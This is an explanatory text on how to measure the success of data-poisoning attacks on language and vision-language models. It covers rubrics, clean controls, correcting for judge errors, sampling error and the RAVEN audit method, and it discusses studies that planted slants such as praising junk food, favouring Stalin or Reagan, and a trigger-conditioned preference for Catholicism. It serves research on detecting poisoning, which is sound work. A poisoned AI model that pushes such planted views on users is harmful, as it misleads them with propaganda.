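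The project calls its result a conservative baseline, partly because it assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news visits only once a month, though many must visit more often. Its count of Ukraine searches also leaves out related terms such as "war". Correcting either would raise the estimate.

Other assumptions could make it too high. The project based *k* on Google Trends, which shows how popular topics are relative to one another. In its example, "FIFA World Cup" scores 100 and "Trump" scores 50, so Trump accounts for a third of the searches. Adding another topic that scores 100 would cut that to a fifth, even if people's searches stayed the same. The result therefore depends on which topics the project included. People also may not ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google.

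The 18% rate comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, which asked four chatbots more than 300 neutral, biased, or malicious questions about the war. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that Russian sources appeared more often in answers to the biased and malicious questions. Applying the 18% rate to the public assumes that ordinary users ask loaded questions as often as the researchers did.

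Dividing the final figure by 0.18 shows that the project assumes about 2.8 million chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. If only 5% of them supported false claims, as in Alyukov and colleagues' test, the total would be about 140,000. That test used questions based on known disinformation, so the rate for ordinary questions could be lower.

The two rates also measure different things. An answer can cite a Russian source and warn the reader about it, as many that cited Pravda sites did. The estimate of 500,000 counts answers that may have exposed people to Russian sources, not people who changed their minds. It amounts to roughly one such answer a month for every 900 of the EU's about 450 million residents.

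## How to measure success against a concept

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat propaganda differ partly because researchers count different responses as repeating it. Poisoning experiments that target a concept have the same problem. Suppose a researcher has poisoned a vision-language model to describe junk food as healthy, as in Shadowcast, and wants to know how often the attack works.

The quickest test is to search each answer for the words "healthy food", but this produces both false negatives and false positives. It misses "This meal is good for health", which means what the attacker wants, and accepts "This is not healthy food", which means the opposite. A longer list of phrases would catch more favourable answers, but also more denials, such as "Nobody would call this good for health".

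Missed answers and wrongly accepted ones can cancel out. Suppose 40 of 100 answers praise the food. If the search finds 20 of these and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 60, the measured success rate is 40%. That rate is correct, even though the search misjudged 40 answers, so a plausible total doesn't show that a test works.

### A rubric and a graded score

A better test starts with a rubric, a set of written rules that a person or a model judge uses to score each answer. For this attack, the score could depend on how healthy the answer as a whole makes the pictured food sound.

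| Score | Verdict on the food | Example for a picture of a hamburger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly unhealthy | It is high in salt and fat, so save it for rare occasions. |
| 2 | Mostly unhealthy | It has some protein but too much fat for a regular meal. |
| 3 | Balanced, or no verdict | It is a hamburger with cheese and lettuce. |
| 4 | Mostly healthy | It is a fairly nutritious meal, though a little salty. |
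| 5 | Clearly healthy | It is a wholesome choice for every day. |

The researcher might count scores of 4 and 5 as successes. The rubric should also specify, before anyone sees the results, how to score refusals, answers that call the food healthy "in moderation", and answers that only report what the restaurant claims. Answers that praise broccoli when the picture shows none need a separate mark, which Shadowcast's judge did not give them. Whoever applies the rubric should not know which model wrote each answer, a precaution the clinicians took in the study of medical misinformation.

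In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to be negative about a public figure they call Entity-X, then scored the models' answers on a five-point scale. Mistral-7B's answers averaged about 2.0 on Entity-X and 3.8 on other subjects, and 88% of its answers about Entity-X scored 1 or 2.

Reporting both the average and the share of successes helps, because very different changes can produce the same average. If every answer about hamburgers moves from 2 to 3, the average rises by one point but no answer counts as a success. If a third of the answers jump from 2 to 5 and the rest stay the same, the average rises by the same amount, but a third of users are now told that hamburgers are an excellent choice.

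The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. In another experiment, Min and colleagues raised the share of slanted examples in Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning data from 25% to 75%. On the five-point scale, the average for Entity-X rose only from 2.20 to 2.22. On a separate negativity scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.70 to 0.79, which suggests a stronger attack. But negativity on unrelated subjects also rose, from 0.32 to 0.40, so the gap between Entity-X and unrelated subjects barely changed.

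GPT-4o-mini both wrote the slanted training answers in these experiments and scored the results. It might detect negativity more easily in its own style of writing than in other text, so a judge that did not help create the poisoned data would give stronger evidence.

### Coverage and spillover

Shadowcast's junk-food test covered only hamburgers. Testing on a wider set of pictures would measure how much of the concept the planted behaviour reaches (coverage) and how far it spreads beyond the concept (spillover).

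| Test pictures | Examples | What a higher score than the clean control's would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of a food in the poison | Hamburgers | The behaviour extends beyond the training photographs |
| Junk food that was not in the poison | Sweets, doughnuts, crisps | The behaviour covers the wider concept |
| Similar things outside the concept | Salads, omelettes, sandwiches | The behaviour has spilled over to other food |
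| Unrelated things | Cigarettes, power tools | The model now calls almost anything healthy |

A clean model already scores plain salads as healthy, so their scores have little room to rise. Plain salads can reveal a model that has swapped the two concepts and now scores salads as unhealthy, but they are less useful for detecting a model that now scores all food too high. For that, the researcher needs dishes that a clean model would score near the middle, such as a salad with fried chicken and a creamy dressing.

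The researcher should report the success rate for each group separately, because an average doesn't show which groups the attack hardly works on. An attack that works on 90% of hamburger pictures and 10% of sweet pictures has an average success rate of 50% if the test contains equal numbers of each, and 74% if four-fifths of the pictures show hamburgers.

The boundary of the concept depends on what the attacker wants. Praise for sweets is a success for an attacker who wants to promote junk food in general, but it is spillover for a hamburger chain promoting only its own products. A researcher who draws the boundary after seeing the results can make almost any attack look precise.

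The questions also need to vary. Xu and colleagues mostly asked directly whether the food was healthy, and a model that had learned to answer "Yes" to everything would do well on that test. Asking whether the food is unhealthy would expose such a model. An open request, such as "Describe the picture", shows whether the model makes the claim when the prompt doesn't mention health. A practical question, such as whether the meal would suit someone with high blood pressure, shows whether the claim affects the model's advice.

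### The clean control

A poisoned model's success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean control. In Shadowcast, the clean model already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test pictures. With that 50% baseline, a raw success rate of 90% would be a gain of 40 percentage points. If the baseline for hamburgers were 5%, a raw rate of 60% would be a gain of 55 points, a larger effect despite the lower raw rate.

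The gain alone can also mislead, because an attack with a 50% baseline cannot gain more than 50 points. Reporting both rates shows how much room there was for change.

The two models should answer the same questions about the same pictures so that the researcher can count how many answers changed in each direction. A gain of 40 points could mean that 40 of 100 answers became favourable and none became unfavourable, or that 45 became favourable and five became unfavourable. The second result would suggest that the training had also made the model less consistent.

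The control model has to go through the same training as the poisoned model, but on clean data, because even clean training can change the behaviour being measured. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B claim to be smarter than people and other models. The model made this claim 0% of the time before fine-tuning, 10% after fine-tuning on clean data and 100% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would have overstated the poison's effect by ten percentage points.

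For the junk-food attack, the best control would be a model trained on the same clean data plus ordinary pictures of the same meals, equal in number to the poisoned pictures. Min and colleagues took a similar precaution with Entity-X. They tested the original models and also versions that went through the same training with shuffled labels on the examples about the target. Both kinds of control behaved alike, so the extra training alone is unlikely to have caused the negative stance.

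The researcher can repeat the comparison with different amounts of poison or after further training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's persistence as its success rate after a later change to the model. The control needs the same later change, since further training could also change the baseline. Fendley and colleagues also found few standard measures that apply across tasks, so "success rates" from two papers may not be comparable.

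### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A test with thousands of answers usually needs a model judge, and the judge will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it counts as failures. Researchers estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also scored.

The observed success rate includes real successes that the judge recognised and failures that it wrongly accepted:

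$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

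In an invented example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. It counts 40% of the poisoned model's answers and 15% of the clean model's as successes. The table shows what makes up those rates.

| Per 1,000 answers | Poisoned model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 353 | 59 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 335 | 56 |
| Failures that the judge wrongly counts | 65 | 94 |
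| Observed success rate | 40% | 15% |
| Corrected success rate | 35% | 6% |

Most of the clean model's apparent successes are the judge's mistakes. Correcting for them lowers both models' success rates but raises the gain from 25 points to about 29, because the mistakes had made the models look more similar than they are.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. In the junk-food example, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above that. Even if a model never praised junk food, this judge would report a success rate of 10%. A researcher who tested a very weak attack without a control could mistake those errors for an effect of the attack.

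The correction needs separate figures for how often the judge agrees with human raters on successes and on failures. If 95% of the answers in a sample are failures, a judge that rejects everything will agree with people 95% of the time while missing every success. Shadowcast's judge agreed with people on 99% of answers, which is reassuring, but that figure combines successes and failures.

### When the judge treats the two models differently

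Measuring the judge's errors once and using the same correction for both models works only if those errors depend on whether an answer is a success and not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the correction still works when the test answers contain a different proportion of successes from the calibration set.

This assumption could easily fail in a poisoning experiment. The clean model may write blunt answers that are easy to score, such as "No, this is fatty". The poisoned model may praise the lettuce before saying that the meal is unhealthy, and the judge may wrongly count that answer as a success. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 for the clean model but 0.70 for the poisoned one. The poisoned model's corrected rate then falls from 35% to 15%, and the gain shrinks from 29 points to about nine.

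Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences like this in real data. He compared judges' verdicts on answers that two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. He measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the correction formula. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

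| Subject | Judge | Quality on Gemma 3's answers | Quality on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The very low scores are also a problem because the formula divides by them. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large.

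Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model. He also tested PPI++, which takes the success rate in the sample that people scored and adjusts it by how the judge's verdicts on the full test differ from its verdicts on that sample. In his simulations, PPI++ remained more reliable than the standard correction when the judge was poor. It needs human scores for each model's own answers, so it requires more human scoring than a shared correction.

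These studies concern answers that are correct or incorrect. People can disagree more about whether an answer is slanted, but Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right score or have a rule for settling disputes. So for the junk-food test, at least two people should score each calibration answer independently. If they often disagree about what counts as a 4, the researcher needs to improve the rubric before trying to correct the judge.

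### Sampling error

A success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points with 200 test answers and about 14 points with 50. These margins account only for random variation in the choice of test questions.

The calibration set also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines it with the uncertainty from the test answers. Suppose the invented experiment used 200 test answers from each model. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the gain of 29 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the researcher estimated those rates separately for each model, from 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the margin would be about 13 points.

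More test answers cannot make up for a small calibration set. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and reports a success rate of 30%. Even with unlimited test answers, it takes about 200 calibration answers to get a range less than ten percentage points wide.

Asking five questions about each of 200 pictures produces 1,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because a picture that misleads the model on one question will probably mislead it on others. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. When Fiedler resamples, he keeps both models' answers to an item together. In the junk-food test, the researcher should also keep all the questions about one picture together.

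None of these calculations shows what would happen if someone trained the models again. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same poisoned data can differ. Training several poisoned models and several clean ones would measure this variation directly, but few research groups can afford to do so for every condition.

### Three ways to count a planted preference

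Draganov and colleagues tried to make models favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They used several measures to distinguish a planted preference from a tendency to mention its subject.

For each target, Draganov and colleagues wrote 50 versions of a question asking the model to name its favourite, such as its favourite country. They counted how often the model named the exact target, and kept a broader count that included closely related answers, such as Lenin, Khrushchev and Putin for Stalin. They also asked the models to name their least favourite, because a model that had merely learned to say "Reagan" would give his name for that question too.

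The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with one of the two sets of poisoned data. The clean control's rates are in brackets.

| Target | Named as favourite | Target or close relative named as favourite | Named as least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% (2%) | 84% (2%) | 0% (0%) |
| Ronald Reagan | 84% (0%) | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Joseph Stalin | 16% (0%) | 47% (0%) | 0% (36%) |
| United Kingdom | 44% (2%) | 52% (2%) | 4% (0%) |

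The attack on Stalin looks weak if only answers naming him count as successes, but almost half of the answers named either him or a closely related figure. Whether "Lenin" is a partial success or spillover depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted to improve the image of Soviet leaders would be pleased with that answer, but for one who cared only about Stalin, about two-thirds of the successes under the broader measure would be misses.

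Of the three measures, only the one for least favourites helps distinguish a change in the model's stance from a change in how often it says Stalin's name. The clean model named him as its least favourite 36% of the time and the poisoned model never did, which suggests that its stance had changed. However, the evidence is thin because the test probably had only 11 such questions, given that the rates for Stalin are all close to multiples of one-eleventh. The change would then be from four answers to none.

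The other set of poisoned data failed to make GPT-4.1 favour Stalin. The model named him as its favourite 2% of the time and as its least favourite 27% of the time, compared with 9% for the clean control. The broader count was still 24%, against 0% for the control, so a researcher who reported only that count could have presented the result as a modest success.

Some results also give a sense of the sampling error. The broader count includes the exact target, so it can't be lower than the exact count when both use the same answers. Yet for Reagan, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 76% on the exact count and 70% on the broader one. The two counts presumably used separately generated answers, and a six-point gap is unsurprising with 50 questions.

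*Phantom Transfer* reports that poisoned models named the exact target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% for clean controls. The paper attributes these averages to 32 poisoned and 32 clean training runs, but they match only the 16 runs of each kind that used the first set of data. Across all 32 runs of each kind in its tables, the averages are about 44% and 0.2%. The rate for poisoned models ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the model, the target and the data.

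The researchers measured spillover around a trigger in a similarly graded way. They trained models to favour Catholicism only when a question mentioned Reagan, then asked about religion with no added context and with mentions of an unrelated subject (robotics or jazz), the United States, or Reagan. The models named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned the United States, though the increase was smaller than with Reagan. A test that compared only Reagan with jazz would have made the trigger look more precise than it was.

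In another experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Success therefore depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments with a trigger phrase. Papers should report both, since readers can't know in advance which one matters for a new kind of target. Draganov and colleagues also found that none of the data filters they tested consistently stopped the attack.

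Most of the favourite-naming questions limited the answer to about five words. This makes a search for names fairly reliable, because there is little room for a denial or a passing mention. But answers this short don't show whether the models would write a convincing defence of Stalin.

### From a mention to a changed mind

Claims about an attack's success can refer to four different outcomes, and each needs its own test. For example, a poisoned model can produce the attacker's content without adopting the attacker's view, or adopt the view without convincing anyone.

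| Outcome | Test for the junk-food attack | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Content present | Search the answers for vitamins, fibre or a brand name | The model produces the planted material |
| Stance shifted | Score the answers with a rubric and compare them with the clean control's | The poison changed the model's verdict on the food |
| Text credible | Show people the picture and the answer and ask whether they believe it | People would take the answer seriously |
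| Reader persuaded | Assign people at random to read different answers and compare their views afterwards | The answer changes what people think |

PoisonForge's word lists measure whether content is present, but an answer can mention vitamins while saying that a hamburger has few of them. A shift in stance is stronger evidence that the model has adopted the attacker's account.

A text's credibility depends on what else the reader can see, but Shadowcast's raters judged coherence without looking at the picture. A better test would show people the picture with a mix of clean and poisoned answers, then ask which answers they believed and whether anything seemed wrong.

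Even an answer that people believe may not change their minds, because they may already agree with it or not care. To test persuasion, researchers would ask people how healthy they consider hamburgers, show each person an answer from either the poisoned model or the clean one, and ask again. The clean model is needed for comparison because reading any answer about food might change someone's view. Researchers should also ask again months later, since most of the effect in the experiments with AI persuaders faded.

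An attack can have a high success rate but only a small effect on opinion. Suppose the poison raises the share of favourable answers from 50% to 90%, and a favourable answer leaves people's views three points higher on a 100-point scale than an unfavourable one does. The poison then raises the average user's view by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. The attack might still be worthwhile if millions of people use the model, but a 90% success rate doesn't mean that it persuades 90% of them.

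### Auditing a model without a clean control

People outside a company usually have no clean copy of its chatbot. RAVEN, an audit method that Min and colleagues developed, uses other models for comparison instead. It looks for questions that a model answers the same way every time but most other models answer differently.

The researchers wrote 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration and Tesla. They put each question to five models six times. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each model's six answers into groups by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each implied the other. The variation in meaning, called semantic entropy, is

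$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *K* is the number of groups and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the answers in group *i*. If all six answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five agree and one differs, it is 0.45, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

Low entropy alone is not suspicious, because any good model will name the same capital of France if asked six times. RAVEN therefore also compares each model's most typical answer with those of the other four. It flags a case when the entropy is at most 0.3 and at least 60% of the other models disagree (at least three of the four). It then ranks the flagged cases by a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with 40% of the weight on consistency and 60% on disagreement.

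Min and colleagues tested RAVEN on four models they had trained to be negative about Entity-X. It flagged 100% of the relevant questions for Mistral-7B and Llama-2, 83.3% for a DeepSeek model and 71.4% for Llama-3.1. Suspicion scores stayed low for the clean models and for those trained with shuffled labels. This is good evidence that RAVEN can detect a strong, consistent stance. However, it is unclear how many questions the percentages are based on, because the audit had 30 questions about Entity-X and 71.4% of 30 is not a whole number.

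RAVEN also found anomalies in ordinary models. They appeared in nine of the 12 topics, but in only 14 of 1,800 combinations of model and question, or 0.8%. One of them, with a suspicion score of 100, came from asking whether any philosophical arguments support uncertainty about vaccination. Mistral-7B consistently answered that there were none, while the other four models all offered some.

This result does not show that anyone poisoned Mistral-7B. Its developers may have used different data or trained it to be firm about vaccines. RAVEN does not check which answer is right, so it could flag the only model that answered correctly. It also flagged the ordinary version of Llama-3.1 for negative answers about Entity-X, the same behaviour the researchers had planted in other copies. The researchers describe a flag as a reason for further review, not proof of an attack or of anyone's intentions.

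The flags also depend on the judge. The researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with other models. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced all 17 cases found with a slightly looser entropy limit, but two smaller models missed some, including the vaccination case that had received the maximum score.

With six answers, no entropy between 0 and 0.45 is possible, so any limit in that range accepts only unanimous answers. Changing the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore had to leave the number of cases at 14, although the researchers treat this as evidence that the results are robust. The number rose to 17 at a limit of 0.5 and to 25 at 0.8.

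RAVEN requires six matching answers, so it is better at finding rigid stances than partial ones. A poisoned model that gave the slanted answer to a question 70% of the time would do so six times in a row only about 12% of the time. The method would also miss a slant that most of the models shared, perhaps because they were trained on the same poisoned web pages. And it can only find slants on subjects the auditor included.

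Asking a model directly about its preferences is another option, but it can produce many false alarms. In *Phantom Transfer*, a GPT-5 judge read the models' answers and decided whether something seemed wrong. It flagged every test of the model poisoned to favour Reagan, but also 30% of the tests of the clean control. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

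To establish that poisoning caused a suspicious answer, an investigator would need evidence from the model's training. Records might show where the examples on that subject came from. If the developer then retrained the model without the suspect examples and the slant disappeared, that would be strong evidence that those examples had caused it, though not that anyone had planted them.
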